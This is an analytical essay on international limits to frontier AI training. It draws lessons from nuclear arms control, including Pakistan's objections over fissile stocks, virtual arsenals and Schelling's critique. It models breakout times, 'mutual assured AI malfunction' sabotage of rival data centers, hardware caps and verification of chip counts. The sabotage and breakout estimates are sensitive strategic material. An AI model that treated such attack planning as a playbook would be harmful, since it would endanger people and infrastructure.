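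Pakistan has objected since the 1990s to leaving existing stocks out of the proposed fissile material treaty. After the 1998 nuclear tests, its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament said Pakistan could not "agree to freeze inequality" with India (Mian and Nayyar, *Playing the Nuclear Game*). In 2006 another Pakistani ambassador proposed that states with large stocks place material under international safeguards until the unsafeguarded stocks were equal. The Conference's 65 members decide by consensus, so Pakistan alone can block the talks, and it has done so since May 2009. In 2025 it told the UN that a treaty without existing stocks would be a "non-starter" (Pakistan's statement).

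The inequality depends on what one counts. The table converts stocks into simple bombs, using Mian and Nayyar's assumption that each requires 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, 5 kg of weapon-grade plutonium or 10 kg of reactor-grade plutonium. The latest figures apply these amounts to Indian stocks from *Countries*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), and Pakistani stocks from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

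| Material counted | Bombs, 2009 | Bombs, latest |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 100 | 310 |
| India, weapon-grade plutonium only | 140 | 140 |
| India, with reactor-grade plutonium | 840 | 1,130 |

India's weapon-grade figure shows no increase because the newer estimate is lower than the older one would imply. The total of 1,130 could be anywhere from 600 to 1,660. The table leaves out India's enriched uranium, which is for submarines.

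Pakistan had roughly as much weapon-grade material as India in 2009 and now has about twice as much. India is far ahead only if the count includes plutonium it separated from spent power-reactor fuel. IPFM does not consider this plutonium directly available for weapons, because India uses it to fuel its first breeder reactor. Breeder reactors can produce weapon-grade plutonium as they run, and Mian and Nayyar estimated that India's could make enough for almost 20 to 30 weapons a year if it worked well, which few breeder reactors have done.

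Pakistan's complaint is therefore largely about latent capacity. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association predicted in 2010 that Pakistan would object as long as India's "production potential" remained greater than its own.

The deadlock has several other explanations. Pakistan's army runs the nuclear program and had invested in new plutonium reactors that a ban would have made useless. Delay has also let Pakistan keep producing enough material for 14 to 27 warheads a year, according to the estimate in NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. Mian and Nayyar add that Pakistan wanted a nuclear trade deal like India's, and that Washington was reluctant to press Pakistan while it needed help in Afghanistan.

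Pakistan's demand that the treaty cover existing stocks may not be sincere. Dawn's *Pakistan and the FMCT* (2012) argues that Pakistan would never let foreign inspectors verify its stocks, and that any treaty covering stocks would first need the production freeze that Pakistan resists. Pakistan's position has also changed. In October 1998, foreign minister Sartaj Aziz said that scientists saw no harm in signing because Pakistan had enough material to keep the balance.

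Other states may also be relying on Pakistan's objection to avoid opposing the treaty openly. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Clinton in 1999 that Israel would never sign the treaty, and China did not endorse the plan of work proposed in March 2010. If Pakistan dropped its objection, the talks might begin and then stall for other reasons.

Some supporters of a ban on producing fissile material for weapons would give up very little by stopping production. Russia has about 88 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them, the United States has 38.4 tonnes, and China has about 3, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). The update does not list Russia or the United States among the countries still producing material for weapons.

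The closest equivalent for AI would be a ceiling on new chips that did not limit existing ones. At the end of 2025, such a ceiling would have preserved an American advantage of about eight to one. India's reactor fuel also resembles chips that serve customers, because a government can call either one civilian while its rival counts it as military.

### Why some treaties survived unequal capacity

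In all four cases, governments noticed the capacity that a limit would leave unrestricted, and at least one government tried to bargain over it. This is good evidence that the United States and China would do the same. The evidence that unequal capacity prevents agreement is much weaker. Only Pakistan has blocked talks for years while citing such inequality as its main reason, and it had other reasons to refuse.

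The size of the inequality may help explain the different results. The gap in missile uploading capacity under New START was at most about two to one, even with American submarines fully loaded. India's advantage over Pakistan is nearly four to one if the count includes reactor-grade plutonium. The ratio of American to Chinese chips is larger than both of these.

Negotiators also need something they can count or see. Earlier negotiators could count launchers and photograph radars, but they could not agree on how to measure a nation's war potential. Officials can count the chips in declared data centers but not those that smugglers have hidden, so chips fall between these two cases.

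Pakistan could block a fissile material ban because the negotiations required consensus. A training cap between the United States and China would need only those two governments to agree, much as the ABM Treaty and New START each needed only two. But a third country's growth can still undermine a two-country deal, as when Washington would not renew New START without China.

Both the stronger and the weaker side objected. France had the larger army and feared Germany's growth, while Pakistan feared that a ban would make India's lead permanent. Under a training cap, Washington could object to Chinese growth while Beijing objected to the existing American lead. Each government could then offer to accept a limit on itself in return for a limit on the other.

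## Whether breakout capacity on both sides steadies an agreement

Latent compute that negotiators cannot remove might still help steady an agreement. If each state could answer a breakout with its own, neither would gain much by cheating. Nuclear strategists have argued since 1946 about whether such a balance would hold, and most of their arguments also apply to chips.

### Deterrence without weapons

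The idea dates from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of March 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, traces the idea's history in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010). The authority's plants had to be in some country, and its guards could not have stopped that country's army from seizing them. The report therefore proposed spreading the plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could keep pace by seizing theirs.

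Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, similarly argued in 1960 that a country whose factories could rearm it quickly could accept an arms agreement more safely, because its rivals would have less to gain from cheating.

Jonathan Schell, a writer and disarmament campaigner, based a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons on this reasoning in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so any country that rearmed would have to expect others to follow. He would have let countries keep agreed preparations for making weapons, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, he wrote that if a great power such as Russia broke the treaty, other countries could stop it only by returning to nuclear weapons themselves.

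Michael Mazarr, an American defense scholar, developed a less drastic scheme in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (Mazarr, 1995) and in a book he edited two years later. Countries would take their weapons apart but keep the warheads, missiles and guidance systems. They could then reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

The United States has adopted part of this idea. Since the 1990s it has deployed fewer warheads partly because it could bring others back from storage, and later administrations planned to rely more on factories and less on stored warheads. But it has also always kept a large deployed force. India and Pakistan came closer to deterrence without weapons. In 1993 the director of the CIA said that both could assemble weapons in a very short time, and that it made little difference whether they had done so. This ended in 1998, when both tested bombs.

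### Schelling's objection

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought that a disarmed world might be more dangerous than one with some nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he began by asking what it means to "have" the bomb. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It doesn't really, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. A useful answer would be a schedule of how many weapons a state could build by what date. The breakout times for States A and B are a schedule of this kind.

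Schelling argued that in a world without nuclear weapons, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." He expected former nuclear powers to keep detailed plans for rebuilding their weapons and for attacking their rivals' facilities. If war seemed likely, each government would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, so it would start rearming too. The first to finish would hold a brief monopoly, which it could use to bomb its rivals' facilities or demand surrender.

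Kenneth Waltz, a realist scholar, rejected Schell's idea for a related reason. He argued that only finished weapons deter, so one factory cannot deter another from producing them. States whose arsenals can survive an attack have little reason to strike first, and he thought that dismantling those arsenals would make striking first tempting again.

Mazarr replied that states were very unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford was not persuaded, because the first state to rearm might see a strike as its only chance to stop its rival from rearming. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, expected the first rebuilt weapons to steady the rest of the race. Ford answered that if ready weapons have a calming effect, it is hard to see why states should dismantle them.

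Disarmed nuclear powers have never raced to rearm, so none of these writers could cite an example. Critics of virtual arsenals often cite 1914, when German leaders felt they had to attack before Russia finished mobilizing, but Fearon questions the role of first-strike advantages in that crisis, which weakens the comparison.

Schelling also suggested, more hopefully, that once a race had begun, governments might agree to build small arsenals under the inspections already in place for disarmament. Two states leaving a training cap could similarly agree to train models of the same size while inspectors watched. But they would have to reach that agreement just after the previous one had failed, and might have only weeks to do so.

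### What a stable balance requires

Breakout capacity on both sides can deter cheating only if it can survive an attack and the two states have similar breakout times and early warning of each other's moves.

A state that expects to rearm more slowly than its rival has reason to start earlier in a crisis, according to *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, a post on Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum. In the worked example, State B would have to start 133 days before State A to finish a 10²⁸ FLOP training run at the same time, probably before it knew whether the crisis would pass.

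Early warning is useful only if leaders act on it. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, worried that governments would avoid finding a violation because they would then have to rearm. He cited Allied inspectors who ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. Leaders under a training cap could have another reason to hesitate, since answering a breakout at full speed would mean taking chips from paying customers.

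Precautions can also look like a breakout. A government that moved chips from customers to research just in case would look much like one that had decided to break out. Schelling described two old, conflicting aims of crisis planning. Preparations should be hard to notice, so that they do not alarm the rival, but also visible enough that the rival can tell when nobody is making them.

The threat of a matching breakout also has to matter to the state it is meant to deter. Ford observed that a country afraid of its neighbor's conventional army might prefer a world in which both had nuclear weapons to one in which neither did. A promise to match its rearmament would not deter such a country. State A could likewise prefer a training race to no race, because it has five times as many chips and would probably win. State B's promise to race therefore deters State A only if State A would rather have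 no race than one it expects to win, as it might if it thinks the prohibited model is dangerous to everyone.

Other countries can also upset the balance. Brookings (2012) warned that a badly designed treaty abolishing nuclear weapons could lead countries that depend on American protection, such as Japan and Turkey, to seek their own. A race between the United States and China might similarly give their partners reason to start their own AI projects or to withhold chips and data centers.

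### Can a second model answer the first?

A few nuclear weapons that can reach their targets may be enough to deter a rival that has many more. A state that rearms second can therefore restore deterrence without catching up. It is less clear that an AI model trained second would have the same effect.

The second model might also arrive late. If detection takes a month, State B finishes 43 days after State A for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and 163 days after for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, so matching State A within weeks is plausible only for the smaller run. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of about one to two years. This is a rough rule for an open race, but it suggests that China could not count on matching a US model quickly unless it stole the finished model.

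Even if State B responded quickly by training its own model, this would protect against only some dangers. If State A's model found weaknesses in computer networks, State B's model could find and repair many of the same weaknesses. But State A might use its head start to break into State B's data centers and ruin the second training run. If the danger is that nobody can control the first model, training a second would increase that danger.

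A high cap might make a violation less harmful. Kahn thought that large arsenals had this advantage, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance by only a small percentage. Schell wanted disarmed countries to keep missile defenses, so that a small secret force would achieve less. If two states already had strong permitted models, each could use its own for cyber defense and might cope with a slightly stronger model built by the other. But a high cap would also permit more dangerous models, and going from those to a prohibited one would take less work.

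### How well latent compute would survive an attack

Schell thought it vital that no first strike could destroy a country's ability to rearm. Latent compute meets this standard poorly. At the efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, State A's 10 million H100-equivalents would need about 7 gigawatts of server power. Data centers on that scale are hard to hide and, unlike submarines, cannot be moved out of danger.

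Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, two American physicists, suggested using deep tunnels to protect the means of rebuilding nuclear weapons. Ford doubted this would be enough, since a country would need the whole system to survive, not just parts of it. A state could store chips underground too, but training a model would also take a lot of electricity and a way to remove the heat.

Separating the parts of a weapon can make it more vulnerable. Schelling pointed out that an enemy could disable a dismantled missile by destroying the missile, its warhead or the means of bringing them together. A training run likewise needs working chips, power, cooling and networks. If each had a 90% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, all four would survive about 66% of the time.

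Chip factories are even more concentrated, since each country depends mainly on one company for advanced logic chips. An attack on these factories would matter most if the country had also lost installed chips and needed to replace them.

Saved work is much easier to protect, because developers can copy a partly trained model, its data and its code to several places. An attack on one data center therefore need not erase a run's progress. Researchers also keep what they have learned.

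Inspections would improve early warning but also show a possible attacker where the data centers are, a problem Schelling noted with stored warheads. A state that feared losing its computing power in a surprise attack might then train or strike before its rival did.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that cannot match a breakout in time could try to stop it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews an argument by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and therefore to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks on its data centers and power supply. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes relations between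 the leading AI powers.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state mainly threatens to stop its rival from finishing a training run. The weaker side needs less for this than for Schell's balance, because State B would not need a comparable number of chips or a model of its own. It would need to act before State A finished, which for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP means within 63 days of detection.

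MAIM could also support an agreement. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post defending the idea, suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand more transparency. For example, AI systems might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied. The method would depend on technical work that nobody has finished.

Critics mostly doubt that states would carry out the threat. A physical attack on a nuclear power could bring massive retaliation, and AI may improve with no single event that makes it clear when to act. A state that believes its survival is at stake might also keep developing AI despite heavy damage. A training cap would not make retaliation less likely, but it would partly solve the timing problem, because breaking an agreed FLOP limit is a clearer trigger than a suspicion that a rival is close to superintelligence.

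The leading state could instead try to reassure its rival by promising not to misuse its advantage. The rival would find this promise hardest to believe if it were certain that the leader would soon gain powerful new capabilities alone. If the rival were unsure, it would have more reason to wait.

### How much time sabotage could buy

A model posted on an online forum in 2026 estimates how long physical attacks on computing hardware would delay the United States or China in a race to superintelligence. Its author chose a target amount of "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and calculated when each country would reach it with and without an attack.

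The author took the growth of the world's computing power from a published forecast and used Epoch AI's data to help divide it between the United States and China. China starts with 14% of the world total, based on ChinaTalk's estimate, and its share falls to 9% by the time of the attack as the United States restricts chip smuggling, legal imports and rentals. Software progress follows a model by the AI Futures Project in which more computing power also speeds up research. The author then varied how much hardware the attack destroyed, whether it happened once or continued, and how the surviving chips were used afterward.

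| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| One attack that destroys 50–90% of installed chips | Very little delay |
| One attack on chip production | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but mainly if it comes early |
| Both together | A similar peak delay, but the attack remains effective for longer |
| Both, followed by continued destruction of 90% of new chips | The longest delay |

The author concludes that attacks on hardware would delay a determined state by roughly one to five years. In every scenario where the attacks came in the last year of development, the delay was three years or less.

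Installed chips matter less than one might expect because new ones replace them quickly. If an attack had destroyed 90% of the chips in the United States at the end of 2025, the country would have needed about six and a half months to replace them, assuming it received 72% of the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide in 2026. China would have needed about 22 months to replace 90% of its 1.8 million H100-equivalents with Huawei's expected output alone. These simple calculations assume steady deliveries, but they show why the same attack could hurt China for much longer.

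A government can also offset losses by concentrating the surviving chips in one company. In the model, the leading AI company gets 90% of these chips and of later deliveries, and uses them only for research and training. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on chips and production. After a lighter attack, the company could end up with more computing power than it would have had without one.

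For example, OpenAI had an estimated 870,000 H100-equivalents for research in late 2025. If an attack had destroyed half of the estimated 14.4 million in the United States and OpenAI had received 90% of the rest, it would have had about 6.5 million for research, more than seven times as many as before. An attacker would have had to destroy about 93% of the chips in the United States to leave OpenAI with fewer for research than it had before. This calculation again treats all chips as equally useful.

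However, a government can concentrate its chips only once, and in the worked example State A already uses all its chips for the prohibited run. If an attack destroys a share x of them before training begins, the computing time grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − x). The table gives the new computing times if State A replaces none of the lost chips.

| Chips destroyed | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |
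|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 33 days | 333 days |
| 50% | 7 days | 67 days | 667 days |
| 90% | 33 days | 333 days | 3,333 days |

Destroying 90% of State A's chips would add only a month to the smallest training run. It would add more than eight years to the largest, but State B would already have more than a year to try sanctions or diplomacy during that run.

The model's results depend heavily on its forecasts. The delay would be longer if the attacked country received new chips or improved its algorithms more slowly. The author also assumes that construction continues on schedule after an attack. But private investors might refuse to pay for data centers that a foreign military could destroy, and the government would then have to replace their money. The model covers only physical attacks on hardware, so it does not show whether cyberattacks or sanctions would deter a state more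 effectively.

The threat would also be unequal. China would have to attack more sites, with forces less able to operate far from home, and would lose access to some of the Nvidia chips it depends on. The author considers a preemptive Chinese attack almost infeasible and an American one very difficult. MAIM might therefore restrain China more than the United States, even though China has fewer chips and so a greater need for a way to stop its rival.

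Any time gained might be hard to use well. The attacked state would have reason to move its AI work to protected military sites, accept fewer inspections and focus on weapons. Those steps would make it harder to negotiate a new agreement or cooperate on AI safety.

A cap that also limited chip production would change these results. Without new deliveries, a state could not quickly replace the chips it lost, so sabotage would enforce the agreement more effectively. But each state would also have more to fear from a surprise attack by the other, including one by a state that had just broken the cap and wanted to prevent a response.

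## Ways to lengthen breakout times or make them more equal

Negotiators could lengthen breakout times by adding hardware limits to a training cap. Some of these limits would delay both states by about the same number of days. Others would multiply both breakout times, which would also widen the gap between them.

In the formula T = p + C / (N × r), a hardware limit can lengthen preparation (p), reduce the number of usable chips (N) or slow each chip's training work (r). It can also reduce g, the number of chips a state adds each day.

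| Measure | What it changes | Who gives up more | Civilian use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move chips into monitored sites | Detection and response time | The state with more undeclared chips | Very little |
| Switch chips off | p | The state with more chips | Services that run on them |
| Destroy chips | N | The state with more chips | The same services, permanently |
| Limit cluster speed | p, or r if nobody can remove the limit | The state with larger clusters | Some large workloads |
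| Track production | Certainty about N | The state that relies on smuggling | Almost none |
| Halt production | g | The state with higher output | Growth in AI services |
| Control lithography machines | Future growth of g | The state still building its industry | Phones and other electronics too |
| Control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | g | The state whose chips all need it | Mostly AI services |

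### Moving chips into monitored sites

Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each state 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. The state must also send the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it must give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction.

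Companies would lose little under these rules, because large data centers could stay where they are and the owners of smaller clusters could use their chips remotely after the move. But finding the small clusters might take longer than Article V allows. The expected schedule in an appendix to the draft is for authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, with two years allowed for the rest.

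The main benefit of consolidation is that other states could notice a violation sooner and, as Scher and colleagues point out, disable the chips more easily. This would help the United States more than China if American forces can better attack distant sites. Consolidation does not reduce the number of chips a state could use in a breakout, and it might shorten preparation, because chips from many small clusters would already be together in large facilities with power and cooling.

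### Switching chips off or destroying them

Under Article VII, operators must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. A state that broke out could switch them on again, so this measure lengthens preparation only by the restart time. If restarting took 30 days and no other preparation is counted, State A's time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would rise from 3 days to 33 and State B's from 17 to 47, with the gap between them staying at 13 days.

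Destroying chips reduces N directly. Scher and colleagues rejected this option, but they estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough AI infrastructure if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain.

Destroying 99% of each state's chips would cost State A about $309 billion and State B about $62 billion, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, although used chips would be worth less. According to the draft's commentary, the US government could take private chips for public purposes if it compensated the owners.

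A less drastic option would be to store the chips and dismantle the data centers that ran them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take 12 months. State A would have about 7 gigawatts to rebuild, compared with 1.4 for State B.

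### Limiting cluster speed

Article VII also lets the technical body restrict chips' networking speed, computing speed and numerical precision. A limit on networking would disrupt customers less than switching the chips off, because slow networks hamper training much more than inference.

The gain in breakout time depends on how quickly a state could undo the limit. If the state only had to replace cables, the limit would just add the replacement time to p. If engineers built the limit permanently into the chips, r would fall, and cutting r by a factor of ten would lengthen computing time as much as destroying 90% of the chips.

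Current chips lack controls that would reliably withstand a government trying to bypass them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing such controls would take two to five years. They hope technicians could then fit the controls to existing chips within another one to two years, provided inspectors already knew where the chips were.

Their commentary also describes stronger versions for states worried about withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Alternatively, new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. States could also place their data centers in third countries that would confiscate them after a withdrawal.

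If any of these controls worked, a state that broke out would lose most of its chips, whether it had started with 2 million or 10 million. The state would also have given other governments power over chips that its companies and hospitals used every day. Finke assumes states will not have such controls and will comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Tracking and halting production

Under Article VI, inspectors would track new AI chips from the manufacture of logic dies and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips reached a declared site. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Tracking would keep new chips out of undeclared stocks, but it would not slow production by itself.

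The same article's optional limit on yearly production would still let states replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Without this limit, State A could cut its stock to 100,000 chips and then make another 100,000 in less than four days, at the earlier assumed rate of 10 million a year.

The next table shows how long each state would need for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP after cutting its chip stock by 99%. The middle row uses the shortest of the earlier estimates, seven months, for the time between starting a wafer and having a working chip in a data center. It also assumes that factories return to full output immediately.

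| Production during the breakout | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 333 days | 1,667 days |
| Factories restart on the first day | 237 days | 423 days |
| Factories were already running | 46 days | 229 days |

Deep cuts in chips therefore achieve much less if factories can keep supplying new ones. Even if production halts, breakout could still be faster than the first row shows, unless the agreement also removes the factories.

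Gan's model similarly shows why slower chip production could make an agreement last longer. As the follower's breakout gets faster, both countries must pay for more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, this happens after 10.9 months. Both figures depend on invented values for each country's gains and costs.

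A halt would deprive State A of 10 million new chips a year and State B of only 400,000. State B might still object more strongly, because the halt would prevent it from catching up. Both would have fewer chips for AI services as the old ones failed.

### Controlling the slowest inputs

Inspectors can limit chip production by controlling only some of the inputs. The ABM Treaty's radar rules worked this way, restricting the component of a missile defense that took longest to build. For AI chips, the obvious candidates are HBM and the machines that print circuits on wafers with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make HBM for leading AI chips and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

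Limiting HBM would have the faster effect of the two. HBM supply was constraining AI chip output by late 2025, so halving it would roughly halve the output of chips that use HBM. The cut would affect few other industries. But it would not stop all Chinese AI chip production, since Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 950PR uses slower memory.

Lithography controls would act more slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they already have. The controls would also affect more products. AI chips take only a small share of advanced logic output, so a shortage of machines could hurt phone makers long before it stopped AI chip production.

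Article VI requires the Executive Council to approve every transfer of AI chip-making equipment, even between members. The United States and China must both agree, so the United States could stop China from buying foreign tools, and China could block tools for TSMC's new factories in Arizona. The rule would probably hold China back more, because it is further behind and Article VIII also restricts research into better manufacturing.

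### The trade-off between warning and equality

If both states keep the same share k of their chips, both computing times grow by a factor of 1/k, and so does the gap between them. The table applies this to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, again assuming no preparation time and no new chips. In the storage example, each state keeps 1% of its chips running and needs four months to rebuild data centers for the rest.

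| Terms | State A's time | State B's time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 3 days | 17 days | 13 days |
| Each destroys 90% | 33 days | 167 days | 133 days |
| Each destroys 99% | 333 days | 1,667 days | 1,333 days |
| Each stores 99% | 122 days | 135 days | 13 days |
| Each keeps 2 million chips | 17 days | 17 days | None |
| Each keeps 100,000 chips | 333 days | 333 days | None |

Whether the 99% cut helps State B depends on how it would respond to a breakout. Suppose State B takes 30 days to notice the breakout. Without cuts, State A would already have finished its training run. With 99% cuts, State B would have another 303 days to stop the run through sanctions, sabotage or negotiation.

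If State B can only respond by racing, the same cut would make it finish 1,363 days after State A instead of 43. Waiting for better algorithms could reduce the delay to about 535 days at the rate of progress used earlier, still more than twelve times the delay without cuts.

State B may not know in advance which response it could carry out. A year-long run gives it time to try sanctions and then sabotage. But if both fail, it will have lost most of the chips it needed to race.

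Storing chips avoids much of this problem because both states would need months to rebuild before they could use the chips. State B would have 92 days to intervene after detection and would be only 43 days behind if it raced. The real times would probably be longer, since neither state could easily build gigawatts of capacity in four months. But stored chips would provide no civilian services, and governments would have to guard them for years.

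A required notice period before withdrawal would also delay both states equally if both complied. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months. Finke recommends four months, so that members could keep up if a country outside the agreement began building large data centers. A longer period would give members more warning of each other's withdrawal but make it harder to respond to an outsider.

Better algorithms would also gradually offset any cut in hardware. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as assumed earlier, a little over four years of progress would cancel a 99% cut. This is one reason the draft limits research.

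### Why would the stronger state accept equal stocks?

To equalize their stocks at 100,000 chips each, State A would have to give up 99% of its chips and State B 95%. The United States would have to give up about 99.3% of its domestic stock at the end of 2025, and China about 94.4%. OpenAI alone used roughly nine times as many chips for inference in late 2025 as the United States would have left.

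State A would have good reason to prefer a proportional cut. If both states destroyed 99% of their chips, State B would need 1,667 days to break out, compared with 333 days if each kept 100,000 chips. State A would also keep its lead in any race. Equal stocks would still be better for State A than no cuts, because State B needs only 17 days to break out without cuts.

Gan's model supports this concern about equality. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up so much sooner that deterring a breakout takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But that follower gains computing power, while both states in the worked example lose most of theirs.

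State A might still agree if it believed that the prohibited model would endanger everyone, because its extra chips would then be valuable for civilian services but not for winning a race. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their plan, but they accept it because they consider a race worse. A government that disagreed with them about the danger would have little reason to accept that loss.

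State A might also agree to cut its existing chip stockpile in exchange for limits on State B's future output. An American government that believed Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei would have more reason to bargain early, while it could still offer large cuts.

Production quotas could bring the two states' stocks closer in size without destroying working chips. Suppose that 10% of chips fail each year and each state may make 200,000 replacements a year. State B would stay at 2 million chips, while State A would fall from 10 million to about 6.7 million after five years and 4.8 million after ten. State A would accept this more readily than immediate cuts, but the quotas would add little warning time, because State A could still finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a week with 4.8 million chips.

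### How well inspectors could count chips

All these calculations assume that inspectors know how many chips each state has. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most data centers above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. Smaller data centers are much harder to detect. In a test they cite, a program that searched satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

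They caution that this threshold rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A government trying to hide a site would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

Sales records offer another check. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

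They use this figure of a million chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The figure is a judgment about gaps in public records, not evidence that anyone has hidden that many chips. The missing chips probably belong to many owners around the world, and Epoch AI's estimates of total sales are themselves uncertain. But negotiators would have to plan for the possibility that one state controlled a substantial share of the missing chips.

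If a state declares N chips and has another u that inspectors do not know about, its computing time is:

C / ((N + u) × r)

The table shows State B's time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP if it could use its undeclared chips together with the rest.

| Undeclared chips | 2 million declared | 100,000 declared | 20,000 declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 days | 333 days | 1,667 days |
| 10,000 | 17 days | 303 days | 1,111 days |
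| 100,000 | 16 days | 167 days | 278 days |
| 1 million | 11 days | 30 days | 33 days |

Before any cuts, 100,000 undeclared chips would shorten State B's breakout time by less than a day. After both states cut their stocks by 99%, the same chips would shorten it by almost four years and let State B finish before State A, which would need 333 days. With a million undeclared chips, State B would need about a month whether it had declared 20,000 chips or 100,000.

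Inspectors would therefore need to reduce the uncertainty about existing chips before negotiators could rely on very deep cuts. If inspectors could be sure only that State B had no more than 100,000 undeclared chips, no cut in its declared stock could guarantee State A more than 333 days. Tracking production would keep the uncertainty from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins.

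People who build and run data centers could provide evidence that satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a violation spread over many small clusters, because so many people would have to take part. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and offering them asylum.

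Longer breakout times also reduce the amount of monitoring needed. In Gan's model, the rate of detection needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to the time available to respond, so doubling that time halves the monitoring required. With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of catching a secret program in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a program that went ahead would still escape timely detection 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, so a government that feared even one successful breakout would want far more inspection than deterrence requires.

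Inspectors would also need access to sites a state had not declared. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose surprise inspections of suspected sites, modeled on those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country and requires the host to grant access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must first approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory.
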